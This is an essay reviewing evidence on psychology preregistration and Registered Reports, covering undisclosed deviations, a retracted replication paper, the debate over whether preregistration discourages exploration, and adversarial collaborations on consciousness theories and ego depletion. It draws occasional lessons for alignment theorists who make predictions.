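If detailed plans restrain p-hacking and sketchy ones don't, the benefit of preregistration depends largely on how psychologists fill in the forms. Bakker and colleagues compared 53 plans on the Open Science Framework's 26-question form with 53 on a looser form that gave little guidance. They listed 29 choices that a researcher might exploit, such as what to do with outlying values, and scored how far each plan closed off each choice. A randomly chosen plan on the 26-question form had roughly a 75% chance of being stricter than a randomly chosen plan on the looser form, though neither form closed off every choice.

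The longer form's questions may not be the only reason for the improvement, because researchers using it were competing for $1,000 prizes and reviewers at the Center for Open Science checked that they had answered everything. Two coders also counted the hypotheses in each plan, and they agreed on the number for only 14% of the plans. If readers can't agree on how many predictions a plan contains, they can't determine afterwards how many came true.

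In *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues compared 300 plans with the articles that followed. Many plans lacked details that another researcher would need to carry out the study. Researchers often departed from their plans without saying so, mostly in how they collected data, which statistical model they used and whom they excluded. Plans written on more comprehensive forms were again better. The quality of the plans didn't improve over the years covered.

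Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, give the most detailed account of how published articles depart from their preregistered plans. They examined all 23 articles that earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. They had to exclude 11 of the articles' 38 plans, four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan and seven because basic details were missing. Six of those seven didn't describe a statistical analysis.

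That left 27 studies. Two followed their plans in every respect that Claesen and colleagues checked, and one more disclosed all its changes. The other 24 had at least one undisclosed change, and nine of those disclosed none of their changes. Thirteen studies had undisclosed changes to the analysis, and 12 had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding participants.

Claesen and colleagues then contacted the researchers behind all 23 articles and heard back about 19. They changed 14 of their 162 ratings in response to the corrections. Some researchers had altered an analysis because a reviewer asked them to. Others had made copying errors in the plan or had thought a detail too obvious to mention, such as removing people who took part twice from the same internet address. Claesen and colleagues don't accuse anyone of p-hacking, and they didn't work out whether the changes affected the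 conclusions. Their sample is small and comes from the first years of preregistration at one journal.

Their method was also lenient towards vague plans, as they acknowledge. If a plan specified only that the researchers would run a regression, any regression counted as following it, so a researcher could earn a perfect score with a plan that specified almost nothing.

Reviews in other fields found similar problems. According to Claesen and colleagues, Ofosu and Posner read 93 plans by economists and political scientists and found that over a third of the resulting papers departed from the planned hypotheses. In 18%, the researchers tested hypotheses that weren't in the plan, usually without telling the reader. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that researchers had kept to the plan or disclosed every change in only four articles, 28% of its sample.

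*Preregistration specificity and adherence* (Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues) reviewed 20 gambling studies and found undisclosed changes in 65% of them. It also found that plans became more specific between 2017 and 2020 and that researchers kept to them better. The review of 300 plans found no such trend and deserves more weight because it is 15 times as large.

### When a deviation improves a study

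Lakens thinks readers should ask how a deviation from the plan affects a test's severity (how likely it was to expose a false claim) and its validity (whether it answers the question the researcher meant to ask). A deviation can lower one and raise the other, so strict adherence to the plan isn't the goal, and the number of deviations is a poor measure of a study's quality.

Suppose a fire alarm goes off while ten of the psychologist's students are memorising their words, and her plan has no rule for this. If she excludes them before looking at any scores, her test becomes more valid and hardly less severe, because she couldn't have known which way the exclusion would push the result. If she excludes them after noticing that the tea shows an effect only without them, the exclusion may still be sensible, but readers can't tell whether she would have made it if the result had gone the other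 way.

Following the preregistered plan is sometimes a mistake. For example, a researcher might plan a test that assumes scores vary equally in both groups, then find that they don't. The planned test could then give the wrong rate of false positives, and switching to a test without that assumption would restore the rate she specified. She might also deviate because her plan contains errors or leaves out details she forgot to include.

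A researcher who departs from her plan can often show readers how much the change mattered by reporting the results both ways. In one article that Claesen and colleagues examined, the researchers had planned to exclude anyone who failed a check, which removed eight people. They also excluded four others who had plainly ignored the instructions. They disclosed this and reported that including the four changed none of the results. In another article, the researchers had planned to recruit 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and reported the error.

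Lakens and his colleagues are stricter about labels. They think a study should no longer count as preregistered if researchers change the analysis that supports its main claim after seeing the data, and that the researchers should then present it as the record of an open lab notebook. Claesen and colleagues found some change to the analysis in 18 of 27 studies with a badge. Nobody knows how many of those changes came after the researchers had seen the data, or affected the main claim, but a fair number of the studies could lose their badges under this rule.

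Many researchers are afraid to admit that they departed from a preregistered plan. Spitzer and Mueller (2023) surveyed psychologists for *Registered report*. Among those who had never preregistered, 45% worried that departing from a plan would damage a study's credibility. Of those who had preregistered, 17% said they had run into this problem. If readers trust a study less because it lists its changes, authors who leave out their changes will look better than those who report them.

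### A retraction over registration

In 2023 Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The team included Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*. Four laboratories had tried to replicate 16 new findings, using large samples, preregistration and openly described methods. The team reported that 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with about 50% in earlier projects, and attributed this to rigorous practices. They also said they had preregistered all the analyses, for the individual studies and for the project as a whole.

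Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer read the registration. As Collins recounts, they found long descriptions of other calculations but nothing about whether rigorous practices improve replication, which was the claim in the title. The plan also didn't define a successful replication. The choice of definition can more than double the success rate, as Tyner and colleagues found with their 13 criteria.

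The journal retracted the article in September 2024, after an investigation that lasted more than seven months, according to Jessica Hullman's *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). The reasons given in the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), include misstating what the project had set out to test, claiming a preregistration that didn't cover the main analysis, and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

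The retraction doesn't show that the 16 findings were false or that the practices were useless. Even a faultless registration wouldn't have made the paper's argument sound, because no comparison group of laboratories had studied the same findings without the practices. The case does show that a statement that "all analyses were preregistered" is weak evidence until somebody compares the article with its registration. This article had passed peer review at a leading journal, and its authors knew more about preregistration than almost anyone. But Bak-Coleman and Devezer could prove their point only because the plan was public. Without a registration, critics could have suspected that the team chose its measures late, but they couldn't have checked.

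### Why Registered Reports look better

Registered Reports may have a low rate of positive results because researchers use them for hypotheses they doubt. Someone who suspects that a famous effect is false has good reason to want a promise of publication before testing it. O'Mahony's matching doesn't rule this out, since one article can test a safe hypothesis and another on the same topic a doubtful one.

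But doubtful hypotheses in Registered Reports can't explain why ordinary articles reach 96% positive results. Even if every hypothesis were true, researchers would need 96% power to get that many. For the two-group experiment with a correlation of about 0.2, that takes roughly 350 participants, but the median unregistered study in van den Akker's sample had 116. Some designs need fewer people, and some effects are larger. Still, a literature is unlikely to have both only true hypotheses and such high power, so something must be removing negative results.

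A guarantee of publication prevents one way that negative results are lost. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, researchers would get the 44% positive results found in Registered Reports if about 52% of their hypotheses were true. The table shows how much publication bias could matter if researchers elsewhere test equally good hypotheses and journals publish every positive study but only 35% of the negative ones. The false-positive rates for the flexible analyses come from simulations by Simmons and colleagues. Power is 80% in the first two rows. The last row uses 95%, as in the earlier examples, because taking all four liberties also helps researchers find real effects. The share of positive results in that row is then 0.52 × 0.95 + 0.48 × 0.61, or 79%.

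| How researchers analyse their data | Positive results in all studies | Positive results in print |
|---|---|---|
| By a fixed plan | 44% | 69% |
| Choosing between two related outcomes | 46% | 71% |
| Taking all four liberties (95% power) | 79% | 91% |

When researchers follow a fixed plan but have no guarantee of publication, 69% of published results are positive, the same rate that van den Akker and colleagues found for plain preregistrations. The match is partly due to the choice of 35% as the share of negative studies that get published, but it shows that honest researchers with good plans could still produce a literature with a far higher share of positive results than Registered Reports have. For 96% of published results to be positive, journals would have to publish only about 3% of negative studies if everyone followed a plan, or about 15% if everyone took all four liberties and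 so had 95% power.

The table also helps explain why plain preregistration seemed to make no difference. If unregistered researchers usually take one small liberty, a strict plan would lower the published rate of positive results by about two percentage points, which a study of 193 pairs could easily miss. Yet that small liberty nearly doubles the rate of false positives, so counting positive results is a poor way to detect mild p-hacking. If unregistered researchers had usually taken all four liberties and the plans had prevented this, the gap would have been about 22 points (91% against 69%), and van den Akker and colleagues should have seen it. So either the worst habits were rarer in the matched articles than the surveys suggest, or the plans didn't prevent them.

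The reviews of plans make the second possibility easy to believe, and they suggest that outside review is another advantage of Registered Reports. Reviewers can refuse a plan that leaves out the analysis, and they see it again when the results are in. No one has that job for a plain preregistration, and Spitzer and Mueller's survey suggests that reviewers seldom read the plans. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The better plans in Bakker's study had passed a check for completeness, and the economists in Brodeur's study avoided p-hacking only when their plans were specific, but no study has compared Registered Reports with equally detailed plans that nobody reviewed. Review isn't foolproof either, since Claesen and colleagues mention that Hardwicke and Ioannidis found that some accepted plans for Registered Reports weren't publicly available.

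Publication guarantees would need more adapting for alignment theory than outside review would. Much conceptual work on alignment appears on forums and personal websites, where no editor can reject a failed prediction, but a theorist can still keep quiet about one. The nearest equivalent of a guarantee would be for someone else to agree to report the outcome on a fixed date. For outside review, Bakker's coders show why one reader may not be enough: they were trained and had no stake in the answer, yet they usually couldn't agree on how many hypotheses they were reading. Before publishing a prediction, a theorist could give it to two readers who disagree with her and ask each to write down what would count as its coming true.

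## Did preregistration discourage exploration?

Preregistration was meant to prevent false findings, but critics feared early on that it would also prevent true ones. Researchers often discover things they weren't looking for, and psychologists might stop exploring if they had to announce their hypotheses in advance. In 2013 the social psychologist Naomi Ellemers warned psychologists against becoming "methodological fetishists", who judge research by its procedures and forget its purpose. In 2016 Susan Goldin-Meadow, then president of the Association for Psychological Science, asked how anyone could make new discoveries if they had to catalogue their studies before running them.

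### How a plan could get in the way

In *Breaking free*, the political scientist McDermott (2022) makes the strongest version of this case. She doesn't object to scholars choosing to preregister, but she opposes journals requiring it. She argues that most scholars begin with curiosity about something they don't understand, and that they would have no reason to run a study if they already knew what it would show. She cites the $10 billion James Webb Space Telescope, which astronomers launched to see what was out there, without preregistering any hypotheses.

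McDermott and other critics describe several ways in which preregistration might reduce exploration.

- It takes time. A scholar with a surprising result may have to register and run a whole new study before a journal will print it. A senior professor at a rich university can afford that more easily than a junior researcher can.
- It may lower the status of exploratory work. The consumer researchers Pham and Oh, whom McDermott quotes, argue that if journals give far more weight to confirmatory results, researchers have less reason to explore or to report what they find. They also expect researchers to become nervous about running any analysis they haven't registered.
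- Researchers may become attached to their plans. Rubin and Donkin call this "researcher commitment bias": someone who has registered an analysis keeps to it after it turns out to be unsuitable.
- It may change which questions researchers choose. McDermott expects scholars under time pressure to rely on well-used datasets, because they know roughly what is in them and can register safe predictions. Fewer people would then collect new data whose use isn't clear at the outset.

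Preregistration rules allow unplanned analyses, so McDermott overstates the problem when she claims that scholars who preregister can't publish unexpected findings. Researchers may still avoid such analyses if doing them takes extra time or earns them less credit.

### The reply that researchers remain free to explore

Frankenhuis and Nettle (2018), in *Open Science Is Liberating and Can Foster Creativity*, argue that preregistration gives researchers more freedom. Before preregistration, a psychologist who searched her data had to pretend that she had planned the search, and may have felt guilty about it. Now she can search however she likes, as long as she says so. If journals also judge her by the quality of her work, which she controls, rather than by her results, she no longer needs every study to succeed. Frankenhuis and Nettle add that some constraint can help creativity. They cite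 research on product development teams, and suggest that people with unlimited freedom tend to fall back on what they know, such as the questionnaires they have used since graduate school.

Other supporters of preregistration also see a place for exploration. The statistician Andrew Gelman calls preregistration "a floor, not a ceiling", because the plan sets the minimum a researcher will do and doesn't stop her from doing more. In *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*, Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018) describe creativity and verification as alternating, with each making the other more effective. In *Preregistration of exploratory research*, Dirnagl (2020) proposes registering exploratory projects too, and keeping a running log of them.

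These replies deal with what the rules permit, and Frankenhuis and Nettle admit that they don't show researchers will use the freedom. They write that Goldin-Meadow would be right if authors became open about doubt and unplanned analyses but editors and reviewers kept rejecting papers that contain them. They also accept that preparing plans and shared files may take time from more creative work, and that some people may leave science because of this. Both sides therefore agree that whether preregistration discourages exploration depends on how researchers and editors behave.

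### An experiment with a hidden finding

To test whether preregistration discourages exploration, Collins, Whillans and John (2021) had 449 researchers work through an imaginary project in an online survey (*Joy and rigor in behavioral science*). The researchers had data from 1,000 invented people and had to find out whether yoga made people happier, according to Times Higher Education's *Confirmatory research ‘boring and stressful’, says Harvard study* (2021). One group registered a prediction first, a second did the same but also read a message that they could still explore, and a third registered nothing. Everyone then chose which of seven analyses to look at. In one of them, Collins and colleagues had hidden an unexpected difference between men and women in the link between yoga and happiness.

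| | Registered a prediction | Registered nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of analyses viewed, out of seven | 3.79 | 3.48 |
| Viewed the analysis with the hidden finding | 53% | 69% |

The group that read the extra message viewed 3.67 analyses on average. The differences between these averages could be due to chance, but the difference between 53% and 69% was statistically significant. Collins and colleagues concluded that registering a prediction had hindered an interesting discovery.

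In *Can joy and rigor co-exist in science*, Lakens (2021) disagreed. He took the main result to be that, on average, researchers who registered a prediction explored just as much as the others. The participants couldn't have known that one analysis contained a surprise, so he saw no reason why preregistration would discourage them from running that one in particular. He suspected a false positive, because with seven analyses to compare, one might well differ by chance. He thought the reported p-value of 0.01 would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

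Collins and colleagues then made their preregistration public. It showed that they had planned to examine the gender analysis separately, and John pointed out in a reply that this had been their primary hypothesis. Lakens accepted that the test was more severe than he had thought. He left his original objection in the post as an example of how a preregistration helps readers judge a result.

The result is also less likely to be due to chance than Lakens supposed. The estimated effect was 0.70 with a standard error of 0.24, which gives a p-value of about 0.0035. Multiplying that by seven, the usual strict correction for seven tests, gives about 0.025, still below 0.05.

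But he was right that the experiment doesn't show a general loss of exploration. Excluding the gender analysis, researchers who had registered a prediction viewed an average of about 3.3 of the other six analyses, compared with about 2.8 for those who had not. The two groups may have spent their effort on different things. Someone who has just predicted that yoga makes people happier might check that prediction in several ways before she thinks of comparing men with women. This is a guess, since the difference in the totals could be due to chance, but it would explain how preregistration could affect one analysis without changing the total.

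An imaginary project also leaves out much of what motivates researchers. A psychologist who has spent a year collecting data has good reason to get everything she can out of them. Lakens expected researchers in real projects to report every interesting result they could find, and asked for a count of exploratory analyses in published preregistered studies.

### What published articles contain

O'Mahony made such a count for the Registered Reports and matched ordinary articles in her thesis.

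| | Registered Reports | Matched ordinary articles |
|---|---|---|
| Any exploratory analysis | 75% | 57% |
| Any exploratory analysis, among articles that also tested a hypothesis | 71% | 43% |
| Exploratory analysis only | 18% | 29% |
| Any replication | 50% | 31% |
| Direct replication of a study from another article | 28% | 3% |

O'Mahony concludes that people are wrong to think Registered Reports hinder exploratory analysis, but she also gives a reason to be cautious about comparing them with ordinary articles. A Registered Report has to separate planned analyses from unplanned ones, so a coder can easily find the unplanned ones. An ordinary article can present an exploratory result as a test of a hypothesis, and a coder who reads only the article will count it as confirmatory.

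Hidden exploration could account for the whole difference. Among articles that tested a hypothesis, 57% of the ordinary ones appeared to contain no exploratory analysis. If about half of those had contained some but presented it as planned, the true share with exploratory analysis would have been 71%, the same as for Registered Reports. That is a lot of concealment, but it's plausible given what psychologists have admitted in surveys. The comparison therefore shows that exploration is common in Registered Reports, but doesn't establish whether researchers explore more or less in them than in ordinary articles.

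It also counts every article with any exploration equally, so one extra correlation in an article's last paragraph counts as much as a finding nobody had expected. O'Mahony tried to distinguish general exploration from analyses that followed up a stated hypothesis. She found no significant difference between the two kinds of article, but often found the distinction hard to draw.

Some exploration may happen before anyone registers anything. McDermott thinks the easiest way around preregistration is to run several unregistered pilot studies, see what works, and register the version that will succeed. O'Mahony found unregistered studies in 9% of the Registered Reports, but authors don't have to publish their pilots, so this figure is a poor measure of how many they ran. Researchers who work this way are still exploring, but readers learn less about it.

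Soderberg and colleagues' raters, who judged Registered Reports to be more rigorous than ordinary articles, also compared the two on novelty and creativity. On a scale from −4 to +4, where 0 meant no difference, Registered Reports scored 0.13 higher for novelty and 0.22 higher for creativity. Both differences were too small to rule out chance. Plausible values for the novelty difference ranged from −0.24 to 0.49, so if Registered Reports are less novel, the loss is probably small. This is better evidence than a count of exploratory analyses, because the raters judged how original the work was. But they could judge only the studies that researchers had decided to submit, and an author whose idea didn't suit the format would have taken it elsewhere.

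The journal *Cortex*, which had introduced Registered Reports, responded to the worry by creating a format called Exploratory Reports in 2017. It published only 17 between 2018 and March 2024, or about three a year, compared with about 179 empirical articles a year overall. Pham and Oh could see this as a sign that researchers get too little credit for work labelled exploratory, but researchers may also have had no need for a special format. In O'Mahony's sample, 29% of ordinary articles contained only exploratory analysis, so many authors evidently publish such work without it. The low number also doesn't show that preregistration caused a decline, because journals already preferred papers that seemed to confirm a hypothesis.

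### What researchers say about their own work

Some of the proposed mechanisms depend on how researchers feel about exploration and their plans. In the second study in *Joy and rigor in behavioral science*, 400 researchers compared exploratory with confirmatory research. They found exploratory research more enjoyable, motivating and interesting, and less frustrating, boring and anxiety-inducing. They also thought it was less scientific.

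Lakens was struck by how small the differences were. On a seven-point scale, researchers rated their enjoyment of exploratory research at 5.87 on average and confirmatory research at 5.39, so they seem to like both. He also thought the study should have asked about the consequences of the research. Researchers might enjoy having strong support for a claim even if they found the test dull, just as he likes eating from a clean plate but doesn't enjoy washing up.

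The rating of exploratory work as less scientific fits Pham and Oh's argument about status, but it doesn't show that preregistration lowered that status. If preregistered work gets only a little extra credit, exploratory work has lost little by comparison. Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, mention two studies that differ on this. In one, researchers said they would be more confident that a finding would replicate if its authors had used practices such as preregistration. The other found only ambiguous evidence that researchers trust preregistered findings more.

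Sarafoglou and colleagues' survey gives the clearest evidence about time. They asked 299 researchers who had published both preregistered and unregistered studies how preregistration had affected nine aspects of their work, on a scale from 1 to 7 where scores below 4 meant a negative effect. The researchers reported that it had made their analysis plans (6.0) and hypotheses (5.6) more carefully thought through, but that it had also made projects longer (3.1) and somewhat increased stress (3.7). The stress result counts against Frankenhuis and Nettle's guess that researchers would find it relaxing to settle difficult decisions before seeing the data.

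None of the nine questions concerned exploration or creativity. Sarafoglou and colleagues chose the questions' topics after asking 49 researchers to list preregistration's advantages and disadvantages in their own words, so exploration apparently wasn't among the main themes of the answers. But all 49 came from a list of people who had published preregistered studies, which would have excluded anyone who found preregistration so stifling that they avoided it. The main survey also included researchers who had never preregistered, but only 56 of the nearly 2,000 invited gave usable answers. Of those 56, 7% would consider preregistering in future.

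In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, Spitzer and Mueller (2023) asked an open question about the drawbacks of preregistration. Of the 182 people who answered, 7% said that it devalued exploratory research. More named the time it takes (43%) or the loss of flexibility (18%). When asked what might go wrong in the long run if preregistration became compulsory, 13% of 241 people said that it would discourage exploratory research. These people raised the subject without a prompt, so more would probably have agreed if asked directly.

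Spitzer and Mueller also compared the worries of people who had never preregistered with the problems that others had met.

| | Worried about it (94 who had never preregistered) | Had the problem (190 who had preregistered) |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistering takes a long time | 62% | 45% |
| Too little flexibility | 54% | 15% |
| The design needs to change, but can't | 47% | 14% |
| Not knowing what to include | 30% | 41% |

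Researchers who had used preregistration seldom felt trapped by their plans, and Claesen and colleagues, among others, found that published studies often deviated from theirs. Both findings are evidence that attachment to the plan is not a common problem. But the people who preregistered may have chosen projects that were easy to plan, and a researcher who is attached to her plan may not notice that it is holding her back. Nobody knows how often researchers have kept to a registered analysis when a different one would have improved the study.

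### Studies that nobody begins

Most of this evidence concerns what researchers do within a study. It gives little support to the fear that preregistration stops them from exploring data they already have. McDermott's worry about which questions researchers choose is much harder to test, because studies that nobody begins produce no articles to compare.

A loss of open-ended research could easily escape notice in a count of articles that contain exploratory analysis. Suppose psychologists publish 100 articles a year, of which 80 test a hypothesis and 20 are open-ended. All the open-ended articles contain exploratory analysis, as do 70% of the others, so the total is 76. If preregistration becomes the norm and half the open-ended projects are replaced by tests of hypotheses, the total falls only to 73, assuming the 70% share stays the same.

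| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that test a hypothesis | 80 | 90 |
| Open-ended articles | 20 | 10 |
| Share of hypothesis tests with some exploratory analysis | 70% | 70% |
| Share of all articles with some exploratory analysis | 76% | 73% |

Open-ended research has fallen by half, but researchers who test hypotheses explore as much as before. The share of all articles with some exploration has fallen by only three percentage points, and O'Mahony's study included too few articles to reliably detect a change that small.

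Counting only open-ended articles would show the loss more clearly. O'Mahony found that 18% of Registered Reports were open-ended, against 29% of ordinary articles. Registered Reports also included more replications, which are among the easiest studies to plan because someone else has already designed them. McDermott would expect both findings. But researchers could also produce this pattern by using Registered Reports for the projects that suit the format and publishing their other work as ordinary articles, in which case no open-ended work has been lost. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to follow a whole field over time and count the open-ended projects in every format, preferably including grant applications and abandoned drafts.

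Even that count would miss the concepts that researchers never developed. If young researchers need registered tests to get a job, an obvious thing to cut is preparatory work, such as the *kama muta* team's work on the feeling of being moved. They would still publish articles on emotion, and these might be reliable, but readers couldn't tell from them which concepts were missing.

The risk is greater in theoretical work, where exploration mostly consists of trying out definitions, examples and half-formed arguments. An experimenter who doesn't explore her data can leave them for someone else to search, but if an alignment theorist drops an idea because she can't yet attach a prediction to it, other people may never learn about it. A forum whose readers took ideas seriously only when they came with dated forecasts could lose many ideas this way. It would also favour claims about next year's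 models over claims about much later systems, just as McDermott expects scholars to favour familiar datasets.

Theorists can reduce this risk by waiting before they ask anyone to commit to a prediction. A writer who labels a post as exploratory needn't make one, but she should once she or anyone else begins to cite the idea as a reason to expect a particular outcome or to choose one safety plan over another.

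## When rival theorists agreed on tests in advance

A preregistration usually commits a researcher to one hypothesis about one set of data, but alignment theorists would have to commit a whole theory to predictions. The closest precedent for that is adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. They agree on the test, each side's predictions, how to interpret the results and who will run the experiment before anyone collects data. Daniel Kahneman coined the term in the 1980s, after coming up with the approach during a theoretical dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023).

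Consciousness researchers had good reason to agree on tests with their rivals in advance. They still take more than 20 theories seriously, and many of these have experiments in their favour. Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 experiments and found that he could largely predict which theory a study would support from its design alone. Maziarz would call this pre-hacking if researchers deliberately chose designs that favoured their theory, but they may just prefer the methods that make sense to someone who holds it. A rival who has to approve the design can object to such a choice.

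### Two theories of consciousness

The Templeton World Charity Foundation had decided to fund a series of these contests, and in March 2018 it brought 14 theorists, experimenters and philosophers to Seattle for a weekend. The Cogitate Consortium grew out of that meeting and tested two theories.

Global neuronal workspace theory, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, starts from the fact that most of the brain's work is unconscious. A small part of the brain's information passes through a bottleneck into a "workspace", which broadcasts it to other areas for use in decisions and learning. People are conscious of whatever the workspace is broadcasting. New content enters with a sudden burst of activity called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part.

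Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being unified, and describes them mathematically. On this theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its separate parts could do. Its supporters think consciousness most likely arises in a grid-like network towards the back of the brain, in areas that handle perception.

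Nobody can measure the mathematical core of either theory directly in a living brain, so the consortium tested each theory's predictions about location and timing. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* and warn that a theorist could respond to bad results by tying the theory to a different part of the brain while keeping its core.

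### How the rivals derived their predictions

The theorists spent nine months after the workshop working out what their theories implied. They had hoped to include a third family, the higher-order theories, according to which a person is conscious of something only if her brain also represents that she is perceiving it. But they couldn't find predictions that differed enough from those of the workspace theory, so they left higher-order theories for another project. In the alignment debate, Habryka says that his theory and Turner's agree about the near future, but nobody has checked this by comparing the two theories' predictions for a list of possible experiments.

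The most revealing prediction concerned a picture that appears on a screen, stays for a second and vanishes. If the workspace updates whenever the content of experience changes, it should ignite when the picture appears and again when it vanishes, because a blank screen is also something a person sees. Between the two bursts, the brain could store the content silently. According to integrated information theory, the network itself makes up the experience, so it must stay active and connected for as long as the experience lasts.

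| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | The prefrontal cortex must carry it | Mainly the back of the brain; prefrontal activity should add nothing |
| How the brain keeps it going | A prefrontal burst 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears, and another after it vanishes | Activity at the back that lasts as long as the picture |
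| Which areas work in step | Briefly, the prefrontal cortex and the areas that recognise faces and objects | Throughout, those recognition areas and the first visual areas |

For each prediction, the consortium registered what would count as passing or failing, and how central the prediction was to the theory. The prediction in the first row was not critical for integrated information theory, because that theory concerns a network's influence on itself, not what an outside observer can read from it. The criteria were lenient. For instance, a theory passed the first test if researchers could use activity in the brain area it emphasises to tell which of two categories an object a person saw belonged to, for just one pair of categories, and which way the object faced, for just one category.

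### The experiment and its results

The 256 participants viewed faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few specified targets. The consortium scanned 120 participants with functional MRI, which locates activity well but is slow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which tracks fast changes but locates them less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes already implanted in their brains. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. For the two scanning methods, they used a third of the data to refine the analysis, added the refined version to the registered plan, and ran it on the rest.

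On the first prediction, both theories did well with categories. Using the implanted electrodes, the researchers could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time from the back of the brain and about 70% of the time from the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. They could tell which way a face was pointing only from the back of the brain, with one exception. Magnetoencephalography gave 35% accuracy in the prefrontal cortex, compared with 33% for guessing, but the signal may have leaked from elsewhere. Integrated information theory correctly predicted that adding prefrontal activity wouldn't improve accuracy, although the workspace theory allowed for that too.

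The workspace theory did worst on the second prediction. Many prefrontal electrodes recorded a burst when a picture appeared, but none of the 655 showed the predicted pair of bursts. The analysis could detect this pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. Integrated information theory passed, because 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. However, information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, although participants could presumably still see the direction.

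Integrated information theory failed the third prediction, which was critical for both theories. Ferrante and colleagues found some synchrony between the recognition areas and the first visual areas, but it was brief and in slow rhythms, whereas the theory required sustained synchrony in fast ones. The registered measure didn't support the workspace theory either. They did find the brief prefrontal connection that the workspace theory predicted when they used an exploratory measure, based on whether activity in two areas rises and falls together.

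### How the theorists responded

The consortium presented the results to an audience in New York in June 2023, on a chart with green and red marks. Integrated information theory had more green marks, but the project leaders insisted that there was no winner. The neuroscientist Christof Koch also conceded a bet he had made with the philosopher David Chalmers 25 years earlier, that researchers would by then have found the brain activity that underlies consciousness. No leading supporter of either theory publicly gave it up.

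Kahneman had advised the project leaders and warned them that adversaries don't change their minds. When a result is inconvenient, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to accommodate it. Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, told the audience that the results corroborated its claim about the back of the brain. She thought the missing synchrony might be due to limited sampling. Dehaene was pleased that a burst appeared at the start of each picture, even when the picture had nothing to do with the task. He suspected that there was no second burst because participants' minds had wandered and their experience no longer followed the screen.

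Boly's explanation has some basis. Surgeons placed the electrodes where patients needed them, and only 12 were in the first visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. But magnetoencephalography, which doesn't use implanted electrodes, didn't find the predicted synchrony either. Both sides had also agreed beforehand that this combination of methods was the best available.

Dehaene's explanation is less convincing. If wandering minds were the problem, the second burst should have been easier to find when participants were searching for targets in the same category as the pictures. In that condition, information about the pictures was stronger and lasted longer in the prefrontal cortex, but it still didn't return when the pictures vanished. Dehaene could defend his explanation by specifying a task in which minds wouldn't wander and predicting a second burst there. The consortium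 took its standard for such cases from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who accepted that scientists may protect a theory with new assumptions but expected those assumptions to produce successful new predictions.

Dehaene also complained that integrated information theory faced easier tests. He was right about the first prediction, which posed little risk to the theory. But 25 of 657 electrodes were enough for it to pass the second, and the workspace theory would apparently have passed with a similar number, but no electrodes supported it.

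In *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace…’*, proponents of the workspace theory later wrote that several analyses validated its key predictions. One was a burst after the picture appears, within a "predicted time-window" of 200 to 800 milliseconds. Ferrante and colleagues give the registered window as 300 to 500 milliseconds. The wider range may come from earlier work on the theory, and the observed burst may fit both. But because the prediction is on record, anyone can compare the two windows.

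Other researchers doubted that the contest could decide between the theories. The psychologist Olivia Carter told Quanta Magazine that the two were "testing totally different things", since one concerns what an experience is like and the other is closer to a theory of attention and working memory. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that evidence that consciousness is located in the back of the brain supports every theory that puts it there. Likewise, the missing prefrontal signals count against some higher-order theories as well as the workspace theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review of the dispute, argues that the limits of the measurements are a more important lesson than the vagueness of the theories.

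### The accusation of pseudoscience

In September 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They included Hakwan Lau, who had represented higher-order theories at the Seattle workshop. The signatories objected to news coverage that presented the theory as a leading one with experimental support, when the experiment hadn't tested its core. They also objected to its implications, such as that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious. The New York Times (2025) wrote that the study had become caught up in the conflicts its organisers had hoped to avoid.

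Chalmers replied that the theory had many problems but that calling it "pseudoscience" was disproportionate. In 2025 the critics restated their case in *Nature Neuroscience*. Tononi and other supporters answered in the same journal that the dispute was a clash between two scientific paradigms.

The letter was right about the core of integrated information theory, and Ferrante and colleagues agree. But they say the same about the workspace theory, so the objection applies to both. Supporters of integrated information theory had also predicted a specific signal in advance, and the consortium reported that it was absent. Part of the theory is therefore testable, but it is unclear how much of the theory depends on that part.

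### The test of ego depletion

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just exerted self-control do worse on the next task that requires it. Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term in 1998, and it became one of the most cited ideas in psychology. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* tested the idea in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants and found an effect close to zero.

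Baumeister and his fellow proponent Kathleen Vohs had approved the method beforehand. Afterwards, in a statement quoted in Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, they said that discussions had stalled and they had felt under pressure. They said their approval had meant "Sure, go ahead", not that they considered the study a definitive test. Nobody had required them to write down what they thought a failure would mean. They promised to run their own study with well-tested procedures.

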